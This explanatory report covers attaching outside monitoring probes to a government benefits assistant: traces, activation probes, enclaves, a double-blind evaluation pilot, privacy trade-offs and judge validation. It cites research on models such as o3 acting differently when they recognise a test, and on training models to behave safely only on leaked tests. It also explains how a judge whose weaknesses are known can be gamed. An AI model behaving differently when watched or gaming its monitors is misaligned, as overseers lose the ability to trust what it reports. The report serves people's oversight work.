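OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also defines an event that records each evaluation result's name, label and explanation, and its numeric score if there is one. The event belongs to the span it evaluates where possible; otherwise it should carry the identifier of the reply. Its error field would suit the benefits probe's "not measured" cases. The event has no fields for the judge's version or supplier, so providers would have to add them.

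The conventions are not final. Greptime (2026), a database company's blog post, reports that version 1.38 introduced the evaluation event, and found no public timetable for a stable version as of May. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the conventions, which moved to their own repository in June, were still in "Development" as of 21 August, with no official release. A provider can build on them now but should expect to rename some fields later, as software makers had to when version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's supplier.

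Reading traces adds almost no delay, because the software can send them after the reply. But the agency's engineers decide what goes into them, which is a larger problem. Ansari found that all four vendors offer records of retrieved documents and citations, but that nothing in these records would reveal a later alteration. The model's name in a trace is no more secure, because it is only what the vendor's API reported.

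### A step inside an agent's workflow

Suppose the agency lets the assistant take actions as well as answer questions. The claimant asks it to report her new job, and it enters the start date on the form as 14 March instead of 4 March, then replies, "I've reported your new job." A probe that reads only the conversation would probably pass this exchange, but one attached to the step that submits the form detects the wrong date and, if it is authorized to intervene, can stop the form from going out.

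NIST's testbed has this kind of attachment point, since its probes run whenever the pipeline finishes a section of a report.

Some agents also write out their reasoning before they act. How much of this text an outsider can read depends on the vendor. According to Ansari, Anthropic can return the full text, OpenAI returns only summaries, and Google shows the full text in its own console but not through its API. The text may not reflect how the model reached its decision, so a probe shouldn't rely on it as an accurate explanation.

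The developer of the agent software chooses which steps send data to the probe. An agent that can run its own code might also reach a database by a route that no probe covers. Anthropic and Google cryptographically sign some of the model's reasoning, and Google also signs tool calls, so their own systems can confirm that nobody changed the material between steps. Ansari notes that this is not yet proof that a third party could verify.

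If the probe has to approve each step, a two-second delay on each of eight steps makes the claimant wait another 16 seconds. There is also more private data than in a chat, because a tool may return the claimant's entire file, including details about her partner.

### The model's internal states

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. An activation probe looks for a pattern in those numbers. A provider might train one for the benefits assistant like this:

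1. Collect examples with known labels, ideally in pairs that differ in little else. Half are answers that the supplied paragraph supports, and half are answers that it doesn't support.
2. Run the model on every example and save the activations from one layer, for instance at the last token.
3. Fit a simple classifier, which learns one weight for each number in the list.
4. Choose a cut-off using examples that played no part in the fitting.

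To read the result for a new answer, the software multiplies each activation by its weight, adds everything up and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. With only three activations, h = (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), w = (2, −1, 1) and b = −1, the sum is 0.9 and the probability that the answer is unsupported is about 71%. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation still takes far less computation than generating the token, so it adds almost no delay.

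The 71% means that the activations resemble those of the unsupported examples. If those examples also happened to be longer, the classifier may have learned to detect length. It may also do worse on new kinds of text, and the provider has to retrain it for each new model because the same activation values mean something different in each one. The activations derive from what the claimant typed, so they are not anonymous. Only the organisation that runs the model can supply them, so the ombudsman could not easily check that they came from the live model.

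The case for access to models' internal states comes mostly from testing before release. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, starts from the problem that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and that a deceptive model could exploit this.

Apollo Research supports this with an experiment it ran with OpenAI on the model o3. Removing the passages in which the model reasoned that it was in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The post also cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview. The model's written reasoning showed awareness of being in a test 0.8% of the time, while methods that examine the model's internals, including activation probes, found unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time.

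Apollo Research asks for the model's activations and full reasoning, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants outside evaluators to have access equivalent to that of the company's own testers, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

The o3 experiment is the stronger evidence because the model's behaviour changed, but it required editing the model's written reasoning, not reading its activations. The Mythos figures involve internal states, but they don't show how many of the additional detections were correct. Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in better access. I find the case persuasive for testing before release, but it applies less well to the benefits assistant, because a real claimant's question isn't a test.

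Charnock and colleagues draw on the research literature to list developers' reasons for refusing this access. Evaluators who see log-probabilities can work out details of a model's design, such as its size. With gradients (numbers that show how changing each weight would affect the output) and activations, they might recover some of the model's parameters. Leaked details of the safety filters would help attackers, and an evaluator who works for several developers could carry know-how between them. The developer's staff also have to set up and supervise the access.

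Charnock and colleagues think existing safeguards can probably handle most of this. For example, evaluators could work through an API while the model stays on the developer's servers, or inside a secure enclave. But they are considering evaluations that last a few weeks. A probe would need access every day, which makes both the security risk and the workload harder to contain.

### Hardware

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways of attaching a probe to the hardware. Security features built into AI chips could log what the chips do. Network taps could copy the data that passes between chips. Analog sensors could measure things like power use, to check whether a company's declared work accounts for the electricity it consumes.

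The proposals are meant for treaties between states, and cover thousands of chips running for months. None of them would show whether a paragraph about pensioners supports an answer about housing allowance. At best, they could help the ombudsman confirm that the vendor ran the model it named.

Chip makers and data-centre owners are best placed to interfere. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip features. The strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware, and the sensors would probably need a separate, trusted set of computers to repeat some of the declared work. A power meter exposes little about users, but a network tap could expose both their data and the model. Little can be said about delay yet, because many of these devices don't exist. Their paper draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews, and had not been formally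 peer-reviewed.

### What developers offer now

Charnock and colleagues' January 2026 taxonomy covers access for outside evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities. Black-box access lets them question the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities. White-box access lets them view and change the internal states. The researchers combine these types of access with information about the model and time to study it, giving three access levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3.

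Black-box access before release appears to be established practice. Developers have sometimes provided parts of AL2, including log-probabilities and fine-tuning, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government evaluators access to versions of their safety filters. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model. Evaluators also have little time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

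Activation probes are hard to place in this scheme. Charnock and colleagues class only observing activations as grey-box access, but leave it out of AL2, their grey-box level. Apollo Research calls it white-box access. A provider that wants this access should therefore specify what it needs, such as read-only activations from one layer, and not rely on these labels.

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy is more relevant to probes because it covers systems in use. It rates fifteen of the twenty mechanisms as deployable, based on vendors' documentation from May. Customers can already get request logs, token counts, records of retrieved documents and, in some form, the model's reasoning. No vendor in the taxonomy sells monitoring of internal states, and none offers proof through its model API that a reply came from a secure enclave. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgement. A second person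 rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

"Deployable" here means only that a commercial product supplies the underlying technique. Ansari also rated each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, which differ in resources and role. Records of retrieved documents and citations gave only partial protection against four, failed against two and were not relevant to the other six. A citation probe depends on these records, so it needs a separate check on whether they are complete.

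### The choice for the benefits assistant

The benefits probe should read traces. They can hold the question, the final reply and the cited paragraphs together, which a gateway in either position can't do alone. Reading traces won't make claimants wait longer, and the assistant keeps working if the probe breaks down. The agency would have to turn on message recording, add the text of the cited paragraphs and send the provider a copy of each trace as soon as the reply goes out, so that nobody has weeks to alter the records. An activation probe would need the vendor's permission, and the text is enough for comparing an answer with a paragraph.

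The weakness is that the agency writes the traces. The ombudsman can check them by asking 200 test questions each month through the public page, at random times and from ordinary internet connections. She saves the replies and asks the provider to find all 200 in its records. If the agency is losing 5% of its traces at random, she is almost certain to notice.

A dishonest agency might instead delete half of the faulty answers, which is only 0.6% of all answers. If her questions draw faulty answers at the usual rate and the agency can't tell which questions are hers, she has about a 70% chance each month of finding at least one reply missing. The agency would be very unlikely to go undetected for a year. The provider then leaves her questions out of the monthly figure.

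If the agency later lets the assistant submit forms, it should add a second probe at the submission step, because a trace arrives too late to stop a wrong form.

### The attachment points compared

| Attachment point | What the probe sees | What it misses | Who could alter the data first | Delay for users | Privacy cost | On offer now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Replies to its own questions | Real conversations | The operator, by recognising the tester | None | Very low | Yes, within rate limits |
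| Gateway | Requests and responses | The source text or later edits to the reply, depending on its position | Whoever runs the gateway, or engineers who route traffic around it | Almost none for a copy; the full checking time if it holds replies | High, as it receives everything users type | Yes |
| Logs and traces | Every step that the operator records | Text that the operator omits or shortens | The operator | Almost none | High if they include messages | Yes, but the shared conventions are unfinished |
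| Workflow step | Actions and their details, before they take effect | Actions by a route that no probe covers | The developer of the agent software | Adds up if the probe must approve each step | Very high, as tools may return whole files | Yes for tool calls; access to reasoning varies |
| Internal states | Patterns in the activations | Facts outside the model, such as a change in the guidance | Whoever runs the model | Almost none | High, as activations derive from users' text | No vendor in Ansari's taxonomy sells it |
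| Hardware | Chip activity, data passing between chips, or power use | Whether an answer is right | Chip makers and data-centre owners | Unknown for most designs | Low for power sensors, high for network taps | Some components exist, but not through model APIs |

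## Protecting the model, the users and the probe

Sending the assistant's traces to an outside provider puts several parties' secrets at risk. The vendor wants to protect the model's weights and the software that runs them. Most claimants did not expect another company to read what they told the agency. The provider needs to keep the rubric's exact wording, the cut-off and the cases in the reference set secret, because its judge is easier to fool once people know them.

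The obvious way to protect either the probe or the users' conversations exposes the other. If the provider gives its probe to the agency, the conversations stay with the agency, but the agency can study the probe. If the agency sends the conversations to the provider instead, the probe stays secret, but the provider can read the conversations. With an activation probe, the vendor's model also needs protection, because the probe reads the model's internal activations.

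*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation works only if model owners and evaluators can both keep their information private, and that current methods protect evaluators especially badly. A probe on live traffic also has to protect the users.

### What happens without secrecy

Suppose the agency's engineers get a copy of the judge and discover that it tends to pass any sentence that reuses words from the cited paragraph. They instruct the assistant to reuse more words. The assistant still gets 1.2% of its answers wrong, but the judge now catches 45% of the faulty answers instead of 90%. The provider doesn't know this, so it still corrects for a 90% catch rate and publishes an error rate of about 0.6%.

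The engineers may not mean to cheat. Any team with a copy of the judge would be tempted to run it on each answer and rewrite the ones it flags. This would probably help claimants, but the probe would then receive only answers its judge had already passed, so its readings would be useless to the ombudsman.

The provider can still publish the criterion that a cited passage must support its claim. It only needs to withhold the details that would help someone exploit the judge's mistakes.

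Benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare models, already have this problem. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite one study that, on their reading, found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. They cite another in which leaked questions inflated scores, and inflated them more in larger models. A developer could also deliberately train a model to behave safely only on leaked tests (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025). The benefits probe is less vulnerable because claimants write the questions, but the ombudsman's 200 monthly test questions need the same protection as a benchmark.

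A provider that sees everything is a security risk. After a year, the benefits provider would hold 1.2 million conversations, which a thief could take without attacking the agency. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of risk from access to the model itself: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, credential compromise and access persistence. The report, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, followed three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts in all. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project.

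The security principles in the RUSI report include data minimisation (collecting no more data than the task requires) and time-bound access. Time-bound access is hard to apply to a probe, which stays connected for as long as the assistant is in use. The agency could at least make the provider's credentials expire every month unless somebody renews them. Non-disclosure agreements, which Charnock and colleagues list among the legal safeguards, let the agency sue after a leak, but they don't stop the provider from reading everything.

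### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated computing environment whose contents its host cannot read and whose software outsiders can verify. Normally, whoever runs a server can look at the data in its memory, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for. An enclave is meant to prevent the former and reveal the latter. The check on its software is called remote attestation, and in Trask and colleagues' account it works roughly like this:

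1. The chip maker puts secret numbers into each chip during manufacture. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The key disappears when the enclave stops.
3. As each layer of software loads, the layer before it computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
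4. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys for communicating with the outside.
5. An outsider sends the enclave a random number. She gets back a signed report with the fingerprints, the new public key and her number.
6. She checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip, that the number is hers (otherwise the report could be an old one) and that the fingerprints match the software she expects.
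7. If everything matches, she sends her data over a connection tied to that public key, so only this enclave can read it.

A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which program it belongs to. A reproducible build solves this by ensuring that anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical program, and therefore the same fingerprint. A single honest person who gets a different fingerprint can expose a substitution.

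Attestation identifies the software but does not make it trustworthy. A program that leaks every conversation could pass all seven steps. The outsider also has to trust the chip maker, whose lowest-level code is closed, and believe that it won't collude with the cloud company against her.

An enclave also protects data only after the data arrives. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes an enclave for an AI system that scores grant applications, but the applications are received outside it, and that step relies on a log. Similarly, the benefits agency could delete traces before they reached an enclave, so the ombudsman would still need her test questions.

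Two parties who don't trust each other can share an enclave. The standard example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. They both read a short program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and send in their bank balances. Cryptographers can do this without special hardware, but the forum post *Auditor in a box* points out that their methods can require too much computing and communication to be practical.

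An evaluation is harder because each side may also bring secret code. PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, lets a party hide parts of its code if the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so the other party can approve code it cannot fully read.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first evaluation in which a commercial developer kept its model secret and the evaluators kept their questions secret (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). An earlier test in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

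Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and OpenMined supplied PySyft. AVERI, an American institute that works on AI auditing, ran one of the two evaluations with prompts from MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other evaluation with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

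In Trask and colleagues' procedure, one party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch it off but has no other privilege. Both parties request a signed report and check it. They can exchange mock versions of the model and the test to make their programs work together. They then upload the real model, prompts and code, and each reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved, and it sends the results only to the recipients they agreed on.

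Google's enclave was a rented machine in its own cloud with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 chip. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. AVERI decrypted the responses, and its staff graded them. It then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

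Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of the design in three ways. Rewriting the model's software to use only open-source components was too much work, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, because each build uses Google's private signing keys. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

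The last of these seems the most serious. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud company, and here the cloud company was also the organisation the prompts had to be hidden from. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google more than the word "double-blind" suggests, though probably less than if they had sent their prompts through its ordinary API. Half of the technical report's thirty authors list Google as an affiliation, and the report describes no attempt to break into the set-up.

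The pilot also doesn't establish the computing overhead for large models, because Flash Lite is a small model that fits on one chip. The report's figure of less than 5% slowdown comes from NVIDIA's earlier tests, not from the pilot. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) said that such methods needed significant efficiency improvements before they would be viable for frontier systems. Trask and colleagues think the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review, not computing.

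### What live traffic would add

The pilot had no users to protect because the evaluators brought their own prompts. When AVERI's staff decrypted the responses, they read answers to questions AVERI already had. If the benefits provider copied that arrangement, its staff would read claimants' conversations. To prevent that, an automated judge would have to grade the responses inside the enclave too.

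A continuous probe also changes more often than a one-off test. Each new version of the judge has a new fingerprint, so the agency has to approve it. If the vendor's model ran in the same enclave, the agency would have to approve every update to the model as well. The parties to a pilot complete the legal agreements and code review once, but the benefits provider and the agency might have to repeat part of that work every month.

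Repairs are awkward for a related reason. The security model of enclaves assumes fixed software, a problem that *INTCC* (2026) addresses with a framework for interactive work inside them. For example, Confidential Containers, a system for running applications in enclaves, disables the command that lets an engineer work inside a running program, because using it would break the chain of verified software. If the judge stops working, the provider's engineers therefore can't simply log in to find out why.

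None of this rules out using enclaves on live traffic. Google Cloud describes running Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a service that processes AI requests from Apple devices, on enclave hardware from Intel and NVIDIA. Google's private analysis of how people use its AI products is closer to a probe. In that system, a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, reads up to about 100,000 inputs in one batch inside enclaves, as many as the benefits assistant handles in a month. But the system uses only ordinary processors, and Google calls speed and memory a significant challenge for models above 20 billion parameters. A provider that wanted a larger judge would therefore need enclaves with AI chips.

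The model in a test enclave may also differ from the model the public uses. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that publishes signed benchmark results in a public registry, where users can check whether the system they are using passed. A probe on live traffic partly avoids this problem because it measures the answers people received.

### Reading a model's internals without taking them away

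The pilot's evaluators saw only text. With an activation probe, the vendor would worry about what else might leave along with the readings.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 ICML paper, proposes running the model in an enclave with two additions. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the evaluator analytical signals about the model's computations without revealing its raw parameters. A "governed egress pipeline" controls what leaves the enclave and limits how much of the model an evaluator could extract.

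For the benefits assistant, the provider might submit an activation probe to the interface, which would run it and release only the verdicts or a count of them.

A limit on output protects large secrets better than small ones. If up to one megabyte a day can leave the enclave, extracting a model with 700 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 1,900 years. A summary of the model's design could fit on a page, and a claimant's name and diagnosis take perhaps thirty characters, so both could leave on the first day.

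The enclave therefore also has to restrict the kind of output, for example to "supported", "unsupported" and "not measured". Even these verdicts can leak private information if the provider receives one for each conversation. A dishonest provider could write a rubric that returns "unsupported" whenever the claimant mentions cancer. A monthly total would hide which claimants those were.

The ICML paper analyses the remaining risks and describes three deployment arrangements that distribute trust differently. It judges the enclave technology ready for production, but the instrumentation layer is still a design that needs to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes a more general gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have implemented.

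### The measured slowdown

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tried part of a similar design. It ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave on eight NVIDIA H200 chips and copied out activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave made this 33–38% slower. It appeared on the blog of Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform and sells this technology.

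Most of the slowdown came from how vllm-lens collects activations. Generating one token takes hundreds of operations on the AI chip. Software normally records the whole sequence and replays it with a single instruction from the main processor, but vllm-lens has to turn this off so that its code can run at each layer. The main processor then sends every instruction separately, and an enclave encrypts the traffic between the two chips, which slows each exchange.

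The post breaks the effect down by configuration. The times seem to come from another model, which the post doesn't name.

| Configuration | Time outside the enclave | Time inside | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with the shortcut | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Shortcut off, no vllm-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Shortcut off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

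The headline figure compares the slow mode outside the enclave with the slow mode inside it. Normal operation takes 0.445 seconds, while reading activations in an enclave takes 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long. McCann-Sayles and Verma conclude that even software not designed for enclaves works well enough. This may be true for an auditor who can leave a test running overnight, but the benefits assistant's 5.5-second model call would take about 27 seconds if it slowed by the same factor.

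An activation probe's calculation still takes little compute; the delay comes from extracting the activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the shortcut for the layers that the tool doesn't read, but leave this for future work. Until then, a provider could replay a sample of conversations on a separate copy of the model, so that no claimant has to wait.

### Simpler arrangements

Because the benefits probe reads only text, the remaining conflict is between protecting the claimants' conversations and protecting the provider's judge. There are cheaper ways to handle this than an enclave.

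The agency could run the probe on its own computers. Conversations would then stay inside the agency, which is the strongest protection for claimants against outsiders. But the agency would also have the judge, and could test answers against it or change the verdicts before reporting them, so the ombudsman would have to trust the organisation that benefits most from a low number.

The agency could instead redact the traces before sending them. The simplest step is to drop whole fields the judge doesn't need, such as a claimant's account number, address and earlier conversations. Software can then replace names in the remaining text, but it will miss some. If 30,000 conversations a month contain a name and the software finds 98% of them, 600 names still reach the provider each month. A claimant may also be recognisable without her name, if she mentions her triplets and her job at the village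 bakery. Some personal details have to stay because the judge needs them. For example, whether she is below pension age determines whether a paragraph about pensioners applies to her. Claimants therefore have to trust both the software and the provider.

Sampling reduces the number of people affected but gives no extra protection to those in the sample. Even if only 5% of conversations are sampled, a claimant who has ten in a month has a 40% chance that at least one is included. The ombudsman also has to trust whoever draws the sample.

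Releasing only totals protects claimants from the report's readers, but not from whoever does the counting. Even totals can reveal something about one person. If a small office handled only one conversation about a disability benefit, a count of faulty answers by office and benefit would show whether that claimant got one.

Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise, so that the published figures would be almost as likely without any one person's data. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 1, which Google uses per user in one step of its private analysis, including or excluding one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. If the agency counts at most ten flags per claimant, the standard method adds noise of about 14 flags either way. With 6,000 flags in the month, this moves the corrected error rate by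 less than 0.02 percentage points, but it would make the figure for a small office with 20 flags unreliable.

### An arrangement for the benefits assistant

The agency should redact the traces and send them to the provider, which runs the judge on its own computers and publishes only totals. That way the agency has no access to the judge, and nobody who gains from a low count does the counting. Sampling would greatly weaken the ombudsman's check for missing records, because a 5% sample would contain only about ten of her 200 test questions.

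The provider shouldn't send the text to a commercial model's API, because another company would then receive it. It can instead run an open-weight model, which anybody can download. At 100,000 answers a month, one arrives every 26 seconds on average, so a few machines should keep up even at busy times.

Once the judge has scored an answer, the provider can delete the text and the judge's written reasons, which may repeat personal details. The provider keeps the verdict, the version numbers, a reference number and a hash of the redacted reply. The ombudsman looks for her test questions by putting her saved replies through the same redaction software and comparing the hashes. If somebody disputes a verdict, the agency still has the original conversation. The agency should see individual verdicts only for a small random sample, because 100,000 verdicts a month would let it train a good imitation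 of the judge.

Claimants still have to trust the provider for the short time it holds their words. The agency should treat every trace as personal data, even after redaction, and tell claimants that an outside firm checks the answers.

An enclave would remove most of that remaining need for trust, and would be easier to set up here than in Google's pilot because the program that applies the rubric could be open source and the judge an open-weight model. The agency could then inspect all the code, while the rubric went in as encrypted data. But no published trial appears to have tested an outside probe that scores live conversations this way, and a benefits agency is a poor place for the first one. It would make more sense to require an enclave once somebody has run one for several months, or sooner if the probe begins to read claimants' whole files.

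## Validating a probe before use

The probe returns a verdict for every cited answer, even if its judge is inaccurate. In the benefits example, the judge catches 90% of faulty answers and passes 95% of acceptable ones, but those figures are invented. A real provider has to measure both rates for its own judge on a reference set before anybody relies on the probe's readings.

A specificity of 95% may be optimistic for an LLM judge that checks citations. Even with a judge that good, the ombudsman's margin of error would be wider than she probably expects.

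### Checking that the rubric captures the concern

An accurate judge can't make up for the wrong rubric, but a mismatch takes little work to find. The ombudsman could take 30 upheld complaints about the assistant and work out by hand which verdict the rubric requires for each. If twelve of them concern answers that faithfully quoted an outdated leaflet, and the rubric passes those answers, a better judge won't catch them. She can ask for a second probe or accept the gap, but she should know about it before she sees a monthly figure.

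Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Catching One in Five*, a study of their company's AI agent for taking food and drink orders. Reviewers read transcripts of test conversations and found 30 recurring types of fault, such as losing track of what was in the cart or failing to place an order after the customer had confirmed it. Half of these types fell outside the judge's rubric, which covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation.

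The judge often detected the faults anyway. Over 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them described problems with confirming an order or tracking the cart. It filed 113 of those 114 under "brand voice". None of the notes triggered an alarm, because the software that passed or failed each conversation used only crashes and a few fixed checks, not the judge's scores. In one batch of 100 conversations, the software flagged nothing, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

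This is one company's account of its own product, so the proportions may not carry over to other systems. But it shows why a provider should test the whole path from an answer to the published number, not only the judge. The benefits provider could send a few obviously faulty answers through the system and check whether they appear in the monthly count.

### Building the reference set

The validation cases should come from the agency's own traffic, because accuracy on one collection of text may not hold on another. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an automated checker to sort citations into real, fabricated and unverifiable. The researchers accepted its "real" verdicts without review. This step had passed validation on earlier data but failed on the new collection. In a hand-checked sample, the checker's verdicts agreed with blind human labels only 46% of the time,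 partly because it could not distinguish nonexistent works from works its sources didn't cover.

Faulty answers are much harder to collect by random sampling than acceptable ones. A random sample of about 1,010 cited answers from an ordinary month, with 1.2% faulty, would contain around 1,000 acceptable answers and a dozen faulty ones. To find 300 faulty answers this way, caseworkers would have to read 25,000 answers, which would take more than 800 hours at two minutes each.

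Complaints, caseworkers' corrections and the flags of an unrelated judge are better sources of faulty answers than the probe's own flags. A set built from the probe's own flags would contain only faults that the probe catches, so the probe's measured sensitivity would be 100%. If the provider needs 300 faulty answers and finds 60 real ones from the better sources, it can make the other 240 by planting faults in acceptable answers.

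The judge should receive each case exactly as it would in service, after redaction and with the guidance that was in force at the time. The provider needs a separate batch of labelled cases for writing the rubric and choosing the cut-off, and does not open the 1,300 test cases until the probe is finished.

### Labelling the cases

At least two people should label each case without seeing each other's labels or the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of AI systems that recommend films and products, acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict and so biased the labellers towards agreeing with it. Such bias makes a judge look more accurate than it is.

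The labellers also need a written rule for borderline cases. In the study of fabricated citations, a real work cited with the wrong year counted as real, while a real title with another work's authors counted as fabricated. The agency would have to decide, for instance, how to label a link to the paragraph just above the one that supports the assistant's claim.

The provider should then report how far the labellers agreed. A plain percentage is misleading when faults are rare, because two people who each marked a random 5% of answers as faulty would still agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa (κ) allows for this:

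κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two caseworkers agree on 97% of the answers, κ is (0.97 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.68. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in AI systems that search the web, is a good model for validating a probe. It tested its judge on five kinds of classification, with 200 cases for each. Three people independently labelled every case, and the judge's agreement with the majority label ranged from 0.79 to 0.88 on Cohen's kappa.

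Agreement between two LLM judges is much weaker evidence than agreement with human labels, because both judges can make the same mistake. *L-MARS* (2025), which describes a legal research system, reports a κ of 0.68 between judges from two different companies that labeled the same 57 claims. But when people checked 65 claims without seeing the judge's labels, the result fell below the standard set in advance.

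### A wrong label in a public probe library

Human labels can be wrong too. The Cloud Security Alliance's *From Declaration to Detection* (2026), a blog post from an industry body, introduces a library of 20 "probes". These are prompts that a person sends to an AI system, not measurement probes, but somebody still has to label the replies. In the first run, on Claude and Gemini, Gemini's reply to one prompt gave its version as "Gemini 3 Flash, released December 17, 2025". The rater labelled this a contradiction and called the version fabricated because Gemini 3 "does not exist as a public release".

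The rater's stated reason for the label was wrong, because Gemini 3 models existed by the time the post appeared on 27 April 2026. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of LLM judges, cites Google's February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), published in May, reports test results for Gemini 3 Flash. Neither paper confirms the December date, and the model's existence doesn't prove that it wrote the reply.

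The mistake affects two of the four "contradiction" labels that the rater gave Gemini in the nine results the post lists. One label depends entirely on the claim about Gemini 3, and another depends partly on it. The other two are for detailed statements that Gemini had no way to verify, about whom Google had consulted and which features it had rejected. The mistake therefore weakens the post's conclusion that Gemini invents details when a question seems to require a complete answer, but does not refute it.

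A judge tested against these labels would lose a point for missing a fault if it correctly accepted the version name. The library stores every reply with a hash and forbids a system from rating itself, but neither safeguard could prevent this error. Outsiders can find it because the rater published the reply and the reasoning.

A caseworker who remembers last year's deadline could make the same mistake, so the benefits labellers should work from the guidance in force on the day the answer was given and write down a reason for each "faulty" label.

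### Planting known faults

To plant a fault, the provider takes an acceptable answer and changes one thing, such as turning "14 days" into "30 days" or swapping the links of two sentences. A person then checks that the cited paragraph doesn't support the new version.

*Time to REFLECT* used this method on 14 LLM judges. The researchers started from the work of AI research agents, including their reasoning, tool use and final reports. They had a language model insert one fault at a chosen place and leave everything else unchanged. One edit changed "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound. Two annotators with graduate-level expertise checked every pair of original and altered versions, with an agreement of κ = 0.86. After this check, 472 pairs remained.

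In the main test, each judge scored the two versions separately and succeeded if it gave the original a higher score. The highest success rates were 45.7% for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. These figures can't be compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping, because a tie counted as a failure, and a small fault in a long report can easily leave a score out of five unchanged. They also aren't sensitivities, because no judge had to say whether a fault was present. Some of the faults hardly matter. For example, one edit only changed "admits" to "admit", which a judge of research quality might reasonably ignore.

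The judges did much better when they scored one step or passage at a time. GPT-5.4's score on faults in reasoning rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1% to 55.4%. This is mildly encouraging for the benefits probe, which compares one claim with one paragraph.

Sensitivity depends heavily on which faults the provider plants. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, 14 language models caught 93–100% of the faults when researchers replaced a cited court case with the wrong one. In *Legal Hallucination*, the best system reliably detected citations to cases that didn't exist, but it struggled with wrong page references, misquotations and misrepresented content. A provider could get a high sensitivity by planting only obvious faults, so it should publish the fault types it planted and the result for each.

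A validation report should also give separate detection rates for real and planted faults. Suppose the benefits probe catches 222 of the 240 planted faults (92.5%) but only 48 of the 60 real ones (80%). Its overall rate is 270 of 300, or 90%, but the 80% rate on real faults is probably closer to what the probe will achieve in service.

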